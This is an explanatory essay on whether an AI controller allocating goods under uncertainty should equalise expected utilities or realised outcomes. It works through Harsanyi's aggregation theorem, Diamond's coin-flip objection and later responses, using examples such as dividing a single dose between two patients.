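# Equalising Expected Utilities or Realised Outcomes: Ex Ante and Ex Post Egalitarian Choice by an AI Controller under Uncertainty

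## What is the difference between equal prospects and equal outcomes?

Ex ante and ex post egalitarianism are two ways of favouring the worse-off when a decision has uncertain results. An ex ante egalitarian compares people's prospects, meaning how well each person can expect to do before the uncertainty resolves. An ex post egalitarian compares how well people end up. The two comparisons are the same when nothing is uncertain, but under uncertainty they can lead to opposite choices. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about which one a fair decision-maker should follow. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, the economist Myerson (1981) tied the disagreement to timing, since a society may choose differently depending on whether it assesses welfare before or after the uncertainty resolves.

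An example from Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, shows that a division can equalise prospects without equalising outcomes, or the reverse. Tina fishes only for tuna and Sam only for salmon, and they have three fishing grounds to divide. Two are well known, and each yields 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored: for each species separately, it holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Suppose Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one. Each can expect 10 tons, so their prospects are equal, but 99 times in 100 Sam catches nothing while Tina catches 10 tons. Suppose instead that each takes one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one. Tina's expected catch is then 5 tons and Sam's is 15, which looks unfair in advance, but 99 times in 100 they each catch 5 tons.

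### Controllers, states and utilities

The same problem arises for a controller, an AI system that chooses a policy affecting several people, called its beneficiaries. A policy is a rule for what the controller does in each situation. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per situation, or stochastic, with the controller picking among actions at set odds. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use "policy" in this sense for systems that learn from numerical rewards. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models in the controller's role. Each model was the sole allocator of work among twelve smaller language models, and the study found that most of the 20 put total productivity ahead of equality.

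What a policy does for people also depends on facts that the controller does not yet know. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods under Risk* (Lumet, Bouveret and Lemaître, 2012) considers Earth-observing satellites that several countries own together. A central authority divides up the time slots before anyone knows which ones bad weather will spoil. A state of the world is a complete description of everything uncertain, such as which slots turn out cloudy or how a coin lands. The controller assigns a probability to each state.

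In each state every beneficiary has a utility, a number for how well off that person is. A policy therefore produces a table with one row per person and one column per state, which is how Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, represent an uncertain prospect. A person's expected utility is the average along that person's row, with each state counting in proportion to its probability $p(s)$:

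$$E[u_i] = \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(s)$$

The utilities already include each person's own attitude to risk. If a guaranteed result has utility 0.5 for Ann, it is exactly as good for her as an even chance of 1 or 0. So Ann's dislike of gambling cannot justify a rule that prefers the guaranteed result to the even chance.

A stronger assumption is that utilities are comparable between people. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes this assumption explicitly, and any rule that favours the worst-off needs it, since otherwise nobody can say who is worst off. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that it may make little sense to claim that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie. Comparisons also depend on the scale used for each person's utility. If Ann and Bob each have utility 0.4, doubling all of Bob's numbers makes Ann the worse-off,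 although nothing has changed for either of them.

### Ranking outcomes that are certain

Before it can deal with uncertainty, a controller needs a way to rank outcomes whose utilities it knows. A welfare function $W$ turns the list of everyone's utilities into a single number. The simplest one adds them up, which ignores how utility is distributed. In Endriss's example, utilities of 101 and 0 rank above utilities of 50 and 50.

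An ordered weighted average, or OWA, sorts the utilities from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each by a weight that belongs to its rank, and adds up the results:

$$W(u) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$$

For a controller that favours the worse-off, the weights sum to one and never rise with rank, so $w_1$, the weight on the worst-off person, is at least as large as any other. Machine learning papers usually call this function the generalised Gini welfare function. With equal weights it is the average, and with all the weight on the worst-off person it is the minimum.

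In an example from Endriss, three people share four goods. One allocation gives them utilities of 10, 28 and 25. Another gives everything to the first person and produces utilities of 40, 0 and 25. The second allocation has the higher total, 65 to 63. The first scores higher on an ordered weighted average (OWA) with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, applied from the lowest utility to the highest. It scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 28 = 18.1, while the second scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 15.5.

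Leximin goes further by comparing the worst-off person in each outcome and, if they tie, moving on to the second worst-off, then the third, until it finds a difference. Take one outcome with utilities 9, 2 and 4 and another with utilities 5, 6 and 2. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are (2, 4, 9) and (2, 5, 6). The worst-off tie at 2, and 5 beats 4, so leximin ranks the second outcome higher. No gain to the best-off person in the first outcome, however large, could reverse this. An OWA does allow such trades. With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it scores the first outcome at 4.0 and the second at 3.7. Endriss notes that if each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, the OWA ranking approaches leximin as that fraction shrinks to zero.

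### Two orders of calculation

Under uncertainty the controller has to average over states and also combine the utilities of different people, and it can do these in either order. An ex ante rule computes each person's expected utility first and then applies the welfare function to those expectations:

$$V_{\text{ex ante}} = W\big(E[u_1], \dots, E[u_n]\big)$$

An ex post rule applies the welfare function to the utilities in each state and then takes the expectation:

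$$V_{\text{ex post}} = E\big[W(u_1, \dots, u_n)\big] = \sum_s p(s)\,W\big(u_1(s), \dots, u_n(s)\big)$$

If $W$ is the minimum, the ex ante value is the lowest expected utility any person has. The ex post value is the expected utility of whoever turns out to be worst off, who may be a different person in each state.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, give an example that uses distance travelled in place of utility, so lower is better. Two people live at opposite ends of a line, each one unit from the middle, and a planner has to place a facility that both will travel to. If the planner builds it in the middle, each person travels 1. If the planner tosses a coin to choose one of the two homes as the site, each person travels 0 or 2 with equal chances, an expected distance of 1. The ex ante order compares the largest expected distance, so it ranks the coin toss as equal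 to the middle. The coin toss is twice as bad when measured by the expected largest distance, because someone travels 2 whichever way the coin lands.

The uncertainty can come from the objects themselves rather than from a coin that the controller tosses. In an example by Lumet and colleagues, two people have already received two objects each, and any object may be broken and worthless. The first person's objects are worth 10 and 7 and work with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The second person's are worth 8 and 4 and work with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. Their expected utilities are therefore 9.4 and 8.4, and the ex ante value under the minimum is the lower of these, 8.4. The ex post value is lower still, because in many states one person or the other has a broken object. Lumet and colleagues report it as 4.66, but the probabilities and utilities they list give 6.45.

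If $W$ is a plain sum, the order makes no difference. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, whether or not the people's fortunes are linked:

$$E[u_{\text{Ann}} + u_{\text{Bob}}] = E[u_{\text{Ann}}] + E[u_{\text{Bob}}]$$

A utilitarian controller, which maximises total utility, can thus ignore the dispute. So can a controller that maximises any weighted sum in which each person keeps the same weight in every state. This is not true of an OWA, because it assigns weights by rank, and a person's rank can change from one state to the next.

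Ex ante, leximin applies directly to the list of expected utilities. Ex post, it gives no number to average across outcomes, because it only ranks distributions. One natural ex post version compares expected order statistics, starting with the expected utility of whoever turns out worst-off, then, if there is a tie, that of whoever turns out second worst-off, and so on.

Recent AI research has applied welfare measures to both expected and realised outcomes. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the welfare of expected returns as its objective, where a return is the total reward that a policy collects. It rejects expected welfare on the grounds that it cannot ensure fairness. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when a generative AI tool should query its user, measures welfare over realised outcomes.

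Shi and colleagues compared their language models with some simple strategies, two of which show the size of the gap between equal prospects and equal outcomes. One gives each task to a random recipient, so everyone has the same chance of every new task. The other gives each task to whoever has had the fewest so far. The fairness score is one minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks received, so 1 means everyone got the same number. Fewest-first scored 0.959 and random assignment only 0.817. If the benchmark had scored expected numbers of tasks instead, random assignment would have scored at or very near 1.

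### Four options for Ann and Bob

In a smaller example of the disagreement, a controller has four options for two beneficiaries, Ann and Bob. A fair coin determines the state, heads or tails. The sure gift gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0 in both states. The coin flip gives Ann 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Shared fate gives both 1 on heads and both 0 on tails. The safe split gives each of them 0.4 in both states.

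The first two options come from the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to John Harsanyi's theorem in support of adding up utilities. Mongin and Pivato discuss shared fate alongside these two options in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

The values below use an ordered weighted average (OWA) with weight 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off person. Each pair lists Ann's utility and then Bob's.

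| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Ex ante value | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gift | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coin flip | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe split | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sure gift involves no uncertainty, so both orders give 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. For the same reason, both orders give the safe split 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.4.

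For the coin flip, the ex ante rule uses each person's expected utility of 0.5 and gives a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The ex post rule calculates a value for each state and then takes the expectation. On heads, Bob is worse off and the value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. On tails, Ann is worse off and the value is again 0.3, so the expectation is 0.3.

Shared fate has the same expected utilities as the coin flip, so its ex ante value is also 0.5. Its ex post value is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, which also averages to 0.5.

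The ex ante rule therefore ranks the coin flip above the safe split, 0.5 to 0.4, while the ex post rule ranks the safe split higher, 0.4 to 0.3. With these weights, the rules disagree whenever the safe split gives each person more than 0.3 but less than 0.5. This range widens as the controller gives more weight to the worse-off person. With equal weights, the coin flip's ex post value rises to 0.5 and the rules no longer disagree. With all the weight on the worse-off person, that value drops to 0, and an ex post controller would prefer any equal share above zero to the coin flip.

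The rules also differ in which options they treat as equally good. The ex ante rule ranks the coin flip equal to shared fate, although the coin flip always leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing, while shared fate never creates inequality. The ex post rule ranks the coin flip equal to the sure gift, although the sure gift never gives Bob a chance. Leximin produces the same two rankings as the OWA, including the ties, if its ex post version compares expected order statistics.

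### One dose and two patients

Experiments have already tested whether language models choose one patient for a scarce treatment or give both a chance at it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation to choose between two patients who both needed the one available kidney. Human respondents were often undecided, but the models rarely were, even when the researchers offered a coin flip as a third answer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or similar behaviour, and asked twelve models whether to treat one, treat the other, or pick at random. Most people had favoured the patient without that history. This time the models mostly chose the random pick, and their explanations described allocating by behaviour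 as unfair. They may have chosen it more to avoid penalising patients for their behaviour than to give them equal chances. These experiments also never compared a lottery with a smaller but equal share for each patient, because a kidney cannot be divided.

Suppose an AI controller manages the stock of a remote clinic, and Ann and Bob arrive equally ill with the same infection. One full dose of medicine remains. It cures whoever takes it, which has utility 1, and going without has utility 0. The controller could give the dose to Ann because she registered first (the sure gift), draw lots for it (the coin flip), or halve it, which would give each patient partial relief worth 0.4. The clinic may also have enough of an older drug for both patients. That drug works against only one of two equally likely strains, and Ann and Bob caught the same strain, so they would either both recover or both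 stay ill (shared fate). If the older drug is available, no option scores higher than shared fate under either rule. If it has run out, a controller that applies the 0.7 and 0.3 weights ex ante draws lots for the full dose, and one that applies them ex post halves it.

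## Why did Diamond reject Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities?

A controller that adds up utilities can ignore the dispute over whether to equalise prospects or outcomes. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that every rational society should add up utilities. He derived this conclusion from premises that most economists already accepted, but Diamond's coin flip is a counterexample to one of them.

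### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible result for a fixed group of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out these premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries, from worse to better for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, from worse to better for society, obeys the same axioms.
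- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is a strong form of ex ante Pareto. The expected-utility axioms require a complete and consistent ranking that does not jump when probabilities change very slightly. They also include independence. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, and any probability $\alpha$ above zero:

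$$p \succsim q \iff \alpha p + (1-\alpha)r \;\succsim\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha)r$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ is a gamble that leads to $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and to $r$ otherwise. The usual argument for independence is that only one branch of a gamble happens. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, contrast a lottery with a meal. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally may still care how much of each goes into one dinner. A lottery between the two delivers only one of them, so it doesn't matter how well they go together.

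Harsanyi concluded that a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

In this formula, $U_i(p)$ is person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$, every weight $a_i$ is positive, and $b$ is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

Ann and Bob's options show why the premises lead there. Let $V$ be society's utility for each result, with $V(0,0) = 0$. The coin flip and shared fate both give each person an expected utility of 0.5, so neither person prefers one to the other, and by Pareto society must rank them equal. Because society also obeys expected utility theory, its value for a lottery is the average of its values for the results:

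$$\tfrac12 V(1,1) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(1,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,1)$$

It follows that $V(1,1) = V(1,0) + V(0,1)$, so the value of helping both people is exactly the value of helping Ann plus the value of helping Bob, with no bonus for equality. The general proof has the same structure. Pareto makes society's value depend only on the list of expected utilities, and independence makes that value change linearly with the probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant fits both conditions.

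The theorem does not determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato note that Harsanyi later made them equal by choosing suitable utility scales, a step that none of his premises justifies. But the weights must be equal if utilities are comparable and society treats Ann and Bob alike. The sure gift, the coin flip and shared fate then each have a total of 1, and the safe split has 0.8.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different doubt, about whether the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of \$1,000 or nothing to \$500 for certain. In the theorem, that person's utility then rises more from \$500 to \$1,000 than from nothing to \$500. The difference may reflect only a taste for gambling, rather than how much the money improves the person's life. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did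 not pick out one exact numerical scale, so he was free to supply one. Diamond's objection does not depend on who is right about this.

### The theorem in AI alignment

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have treated the theorem as a design requirement. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI has to combine many people's preferences, and the post concludes that it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

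The post starts from a weaker-looking Pareto premise, that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does. It also assumes that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, for which everyone prefers C to D. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, then everyone prefers A mixed with a tiny chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D. The AI must then prefer the first mixture too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it cannot prefer B to A. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that it cannot prefer A to B either. The AI is therefore indifferent whenever everyone else is, which is the premise that Harsanyi's proof needs.

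The author warns that an AI with an extra term for equality may choose something that everyone likes less. An ex post OWA does this when it picks the safe split over the coin flip, since Ann and Bob both expect more from the coin. But the warning applies only to an AI that keeps the expected-utility axioms. An ex ante OWA never makes a choice that lowers everyone's expected utility. It violates independence instead, and the post's only defence of the axioms is that people widely regard them as necessary for rational agents.

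The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that the premises conflict when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. One answer in the comments on the post is that the AI could apply the Pareto premise to what people would want if they shared the AI's more accurate probabilities.

### Diamond's coin flip

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a two-page comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the premise that society should obey independence. Suppose society has one indivisible good, and Ann and Bob would benefit from it equally. A society that gives their interests equal weight is indifferent between giving it to Ann, with utilities (1, 0), and giving it to Bob, with utilities (0, 1). Now mix each of these results with (1, 0) at even odds. By independence, society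 must remain indifferent:

$$\tfrac12(0,1) + \tfrac12(1,0) \;\sim\; \tfrac12(1,0) + \tfrac12(1,0) = (1,0)$$

The left side is the coin flip and the right side is the sure gift. The same argument works at any odds, so society must be indifferent between all lotteries over who gets the good, including one that gives Bob a one-in-a-million chance. Diamond held that the coin flip is better because, unlike the sure gift, it gives Bob a "fair shake". If he is right, society should not obey independence, and Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities fails.

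Independence implies that a lottery between two options can never be better than the better option, whether or not the two are tied. If Ann would gain 1.01 from the good and Bob 1, a utilitarian society must strictly prefer giving it to Ann, because the total is then 1.01, against an expected total of 1.005 for the coin flip. Someone who shares Diamond's intuition will probably think that a difference of one per cent is too small to justify denying Bob a chance.

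The intuition is old. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, because a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Guarding against partiality is a reason to use a lottery only when the person choosing might be biased. Diamond's claim is stronger because it applies even to a society that is certain to be impartial.

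A version of his example came up in the comments on the LessWrong post. One agent gains 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gains 1 if 90 per cent becomes staples. If they fought for control, each would win with probability 0.3. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off in expectation than fighting would has to prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to either result for certain, and no expected-utility ranking allows this. Another comment proposed tossing a coin before building the AI and giving it a utility function that depends on the result. This gives each agent an even chance, but only because the builders acted on a preference for a fair lottery that the AI does not have.

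Diamond's objection also applies to egalitarians who compare realised outcomes, because any ex post rule that treats people alike ranks the coin flip equal to the sure gift. Mongin and Pivato show that this tie follows even without expected utility theory, as long as society regards two options as equally good when their results are equally good in every state, which is a form of statewise dominance. To agree with Diamond, an egalitarian must therefore care about inequality between people's expected utilities, which an ex ante OWA takes into account.

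### Harsanyi's defence of independence

Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. He answered no to the question in the paper's subtitle, "Do welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality?" In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the axioms absolutely inescapable for policy decisions.

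In *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal lists among Harsanyi's counterarguments that a lottery does not produce an equal allocation. After the coin lands, one person has the good and the other has nothing, just as if the good had been given to one of them outright. If the coin flip were better than the sure gift, it seems that it should lead to a better outcome on either heads or tails, but neither outcome is better.

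Sen answered that Harsanyi was assuming what he needed to prove, since Diamond's example tests whether the axioms are rational for a society. Sen seems right. The argument for independence is that only one branch of a gamble happens, so the other branch cannot affect the value of the one that does. But whether Bob had a fair chance depends on both branches. If he loses on heads, his treatment is fair because he would have won on tails. Someone who thinks only final distributions matter will find this irrelevant, but the axiom gives Diamond no independent reason to agree.

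Harsanyi's other reply was that nature has already held a lottery. Genes, upbringing and luck determined who would be in Ann's position and who in Bob's, and he asked why a lottery run by officials should be any fairer. The reply draws on another of his arguments for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. This observer is as likely to be Ann as Bob, so the sure gift already gives them an even chance of the good, and the coin flip does not improve on it.

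The economist Simon Grant and colleagues answered that a chance of being a different person and a chance of getting a different result need not obey the same axioms. Their distinction is somewhat persuasive, because a coin toss gives Bob himself a chance, while he gains nothing from the fact that an imaginary observer might have been Ann.

Epstein and Segal accept part of Harsanyi's point. He observed that few people would want to use genetic engineering to redistribute genes at random, and they agree that this would be no improvement, because nature's random assignment of genes has already changed who has a claim to what. They add a case that is awkward for utilitarians, in which surgeons can transplant organs without cost or risk. When one person's organ fails, society could either leave the patient with the failed organ or force a randomly chosen person to swap organs with the patient.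 A utilitarian society would be indifferent between these policies.

They also describe two people who differ only in eye colour, one of whom must go to war. If society is indifferent about which of them to draft, a lottery is better than drafting the green-eyed one. But if a rule to draft green-eyed people existed before they were born, the natural assignment of eye colour may already have served as the lottery. Their theory does not settle when the relevant history begins, or whether the two people still have equal claims. In the clinic, Ann may have registered first only because her bus arrived earlier. Diamond's objection leaves open whether the controller should treat that accident as a fair draw.

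### A welfare function without independence

Epstein and Segal show what a society could maximise if it accepts Diamond's objection. They keep expected utility theory for individuals, a strong Pareto condition and continuity, but replace society's independence axiom with two others. Under mixture symmetry, if society is indifferent between two lotteries, a mixture of them at odds of 1 to 2 must be as good as a mixture at odds of 2 to 1, and likewise for any other odds. Under randomisation preference, if society is indifferent between two lotteries but one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, an even mixture must be strictly better than either lottery.

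Epstein and Segal prove that these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents society's ranking. The function must also rise with each person's expected utility and favour averages over extremes:

$$W = \sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}U_iU_j + \sum_i b_iU_i$$

A simple version for Ann and Bob treats them alike:

$$W = A\,(U_{\text{Ann}}^2 + U_{\text{Bob}}^2) + 2\,U_{\text{Ann}}U_{\text{Bob}}, \qquad 0 \le A < 1$$

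The number $A$ determines how much weight the formula gives to equality. As $A$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the square of total utility, which ranks the options in the same order as total utility. With $A = 0.2$, the coin flip scores 0.6, the safe split 0.384 and the sure gift 0.2. A lottery that gives one person a three-in-four chance scores 0.5, whichever person it favours. If independence held, the coin flip, this uneven lottery and the sure gift would be equally good.

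Shared fate also scores 0.6, so the function, like an ex ante OWA, does not account for realised inequality. It also violates statewise dominance, since it ranks the coin flip above the sure gift although the coin flip is no better in either state.

Agreeing with Diamond does not require a quadratic function. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any function that strictly favours averages of expected utilities would express a concern for fair chances, and they base the further restriction to quadratic functions mainly on mixture symmetry. An ex ante OWA also ranks the coin flip above the sure gift, but it violates their randomisation preference axiom. With weights of 0.7 on the lower expected utility and 0.3 on the higher, the sure gift and a certain 0.3 for each person have the same value. Ann prefers the gift and Bob prefers the equal amounts, so the axiom requires an even lottery between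 them to be strictly better. That lottery gives Ann an expected 0.65 and Bob 0.15, so its OWA is also 0.3.

Mixture symmetry is also more questionable than it looks. Suppose society were indifferent to swapping the odds of two equally good lotteries even when the mixture included a third that was just as good. The third could then be a copy of the second, and randomising would never have any value. Epstein and Segal reply that adding a third lottery destroys the symmetry between the other two. This is reasonable, but it means the case for the quadratic form rests on an intuition that holds for two lotteries but not for three.

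Critics also asked whether such a society would want to flip the coin again after it landed. Epstein and Segal answer by letting each person's weight depend on the chances that person has already had.

### Counting a lost draw as a different outcome

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome offered a way to prefer the coin flip without giving up independence. He proposed that a full description of an outcome should include whether people were treated fairly. On this view, Bob losing a fair toss is a different outcome from the controller passing him over under the sure gift, so Diamond was wrong to write both as (1, 0).

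Suppose that being passed over lowers Bob's utility by 0.1. The sure gift then has utilities (1, −0.1) and a total of 0.9, while the coin flip still has a total of 1. A utilitarian can now prefer the coin flip and still obey independence. So can an ex post egalitarian, because an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 falls to 0.23 for the sure gift and stays at 0.3 for the coin flip. But the ex post OWA still ranks the safe split above the coin flip, at 0.4, so redescribing the outcomes can accommodate Diamond's judgement about the sure gift without turning an ex post rule into an ex ante one.

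This method could excuse any violation of independence, because the person choosing can always say that the outcomes were different because of what else might have happened. If every such difference counts, no pattern of choices violates the axiom, so it has no content. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, which excludes arbitrary distinctions. But society must then decide whether a fair draw matters before it can tell whether a preference for the coin flip violates independence, so the axiom can no longer show that Diamond is wrong.

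Broome's proposal also has a more technical problem. Harsanyi's proof assumes that society can rank every lottery over the outcomes. If "Bob lost a fair draw" is an outcome, one of those lotteries produces it with certainty, but a draw that Bob was certain to lose was not fair. Mongin and Pivato make a similar objection to another attempt to redefine outcomes, which fails because proofs of this kind need a rich set of options. So Broome's proposal makes the coin flip compatible with a sum of utilities, but it weakens the argument that society has to use a sum.

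### Changing what individuals value

Another group of proposals keeps the sum of utilities but builds fairness into the individual utilities. One way is to define a result as an allocation together with the procedure that produced it. The utilities of people who care about procedure then depend on how the controller chose, and need not rise in proportion to their chance of winning. Mongin and Pivato describe a related model by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in which each individual gives some weight to both a personal preference and a moral one.

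If Ann and Bob each gain an extra 0.05 from a fair draw, the coin flip has a total of 1.1, against 1 for the sure gift. Counting these gains respects people's own ideas of fairness instead of imposing one, but it also makes fair treatment depend on those ideas. If Bob values the draw at 0.05 and Ann dislikes it by the same amount, the totals are equal again, and society has no reason to give Bob a chance. Diamond's objection was about what a society that gives people equal weight should do for Bob, and it is hard to see why Ann's dislike of fair draws should change that.

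*Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) changes how individuals value chances. Suppose a controller can give \$100 to Ann, or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Let $c$ be the certain amount that is as good for each of them as an even chance of the \$100. Let $e$ be the amount such that giving $e$ to both is as good for society as giving \$100 to one and nothing to the other. By ex ante Pareto, the coin flip is as good for society as giving $c$ to both. The sure gift is as good as giving $e$ to both, so the coin flip is better exactly when $c$ is larger than $e$, which requires society to dislike inequality more than Ann and Bob dislike risk.

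Some alternatives to expected utility theory make this harder. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person weights each possible improvement by a function of its probability. A risk-averse person might square the probability, so that a half chance of a kidney is worth a quarter as much as a certain one. A utilitarian who adds up these values gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for tossing a coin between two patients and 1 for simply giving the kidney to one of them, so should not toss the coin. If people instead overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, the same utilitarian might draw lots among three patients but not between two.

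The paper favours Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley's chance-sensitive utility theory, in which a chance of a good is valuable in itself and its marginal value can fall as the chance grows. If the first half of the probability is worth 0.6 to each patient and the second half 0.4, the coin flip is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the sure gift is worth 1, so a plain utilitarian prefers the coin flip. Falling marginal value also helps to explain why many people prefer a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. When the odds are unknown, the true chance may be above or below a half, and the possible loss of value if it is below outweighs the possible gain if it is above.

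This is the most promising way to reconcile Diamond's view with adding up utilities, because people's attitudes to unknown odds give some independent support for its main assumption. But the paper also makes a strong claim, that a chance is good for a person whether or not that person wants it. This implies that a patient who dies after losing a draw has had something good that a patient who dies without a draw has not, even if neither cared about having a chance. The theory can also recommend unequal chances. If a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$ to Ann and $p$ to Bob, the total is highest when Ann's chance is a quarter and Bob's is three quarters. The paper accepts this possibility, but recommends equal lotteries as a default because planners rarely know how much different people value a chance.

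### Are fair chances good in themselves?

Diamond's judgement that the coin flip is better can rest on the view that fair chances are good in themselves, as chance-sensitive utility theory implies. It can also rest on the more modest view that a lottery is only the best available way to treat equal claims when the good cannot be divided.

Broome defends the modest view. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that utilitarianism cannot explain when fairness calls for a random choice. His own explanation uses claims. A claim is a reason, owed to a person, to give that person a good. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) explains that, for Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two equally ill patients have equal claims to a kidney, but a surgeon cannot divide it between them. As a substitute, a lottery gives each patient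 an equal chance of receiving it.

Fairness in this sense concerns only how people do relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness can be perfect even if the candidates receive nothing. A clinic that threw its last dose away would treat Ann and Bob with perfect fairness, so fairness cannot be the only thing that matters. Broome accepts that other values can outweigh it. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he concluded that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

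Equal chances may also be less than the loser deserves. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that losers need a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances do not provide one unless the result could easily have gone the other way. A controller that chose between Ann and Bob by the last digit of a number that was fixed years ago, but that nobody knows, might give them equal probabilities and still fail to meet this condition.

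The two views of fair chances have different implications when the controller can halve the dose. If fair chances are good in themselves, a half chance of a full cure can be better for each patient than a certain 0.4, and the controller has a reason to compare expected utilities in every decision. On Broome's view, halving the dose satisfies the two claims equally, so the safe split is fairer, and the only remaining argument for the coin flip is that it produces a higher total utility, 1 rather than 0.8. A controller that accepts only this more modest view could compare realised outcomes and draw lots when the claims are equal and it cannot divide the good. Diamond's example is compatible with both views because the good in it is indivisible.

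## What must each side give up?

When the controller can divide the good, an egalitarian has to choose between two principles that are both hard to reject. The first favours the option that gives everyone better prospects, which is the coin flip, since it gives Ann and Bob 0.5 each in expectation and the safe split gives them 0.4. The second favours the option that ranks higher however the coin lands. Under an OWA that puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off, that is the safe split, which scores 0.4 against 0.3.

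A controller that uses an ex ante OWA chooses the coin flip, which violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every state. A controller that uses an ex post OWA chooses the safe split, which violates ex ante Pareto because both people have higher expected utility under the coin flip. To satisfy both principles, the controller would have to judge that (1, 0) is at least as good as (0.4, 0.4), as a utilitarian does.

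This conflict is sharper than the one Diamond found, because the outcome is now worse, rather than merely no better, whichever way the coin lands.

### Any concern for equality leads to the conflict

Even a milder concern for equality conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some choices if a controller applies it ex post. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) prove this in *Inequality and Uncertainty* for every continuous welfare function that counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement when the transfer narrows the gap and wastes nothing.

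The proof starts with a lottery that assigns the same set of unequal utilities in every possible order, with equal chances. The coin flip is the simplest case. Everyone's expected utility is then the average, $k$. Let $r$ be the lottery's ex post value and $s$ its ex ante value. Because each outcome is unequal, $r$ is lower than $s$. Giving everyone $k$ for certain is worth $s$ under both rules. Giving everyone $k - d$ for certain is still worth more than $r$ if $d > 0$ is small enough. The ex post rule therefore prefers this option to the lottery, although it lowers everyone's expected utility by $d$.

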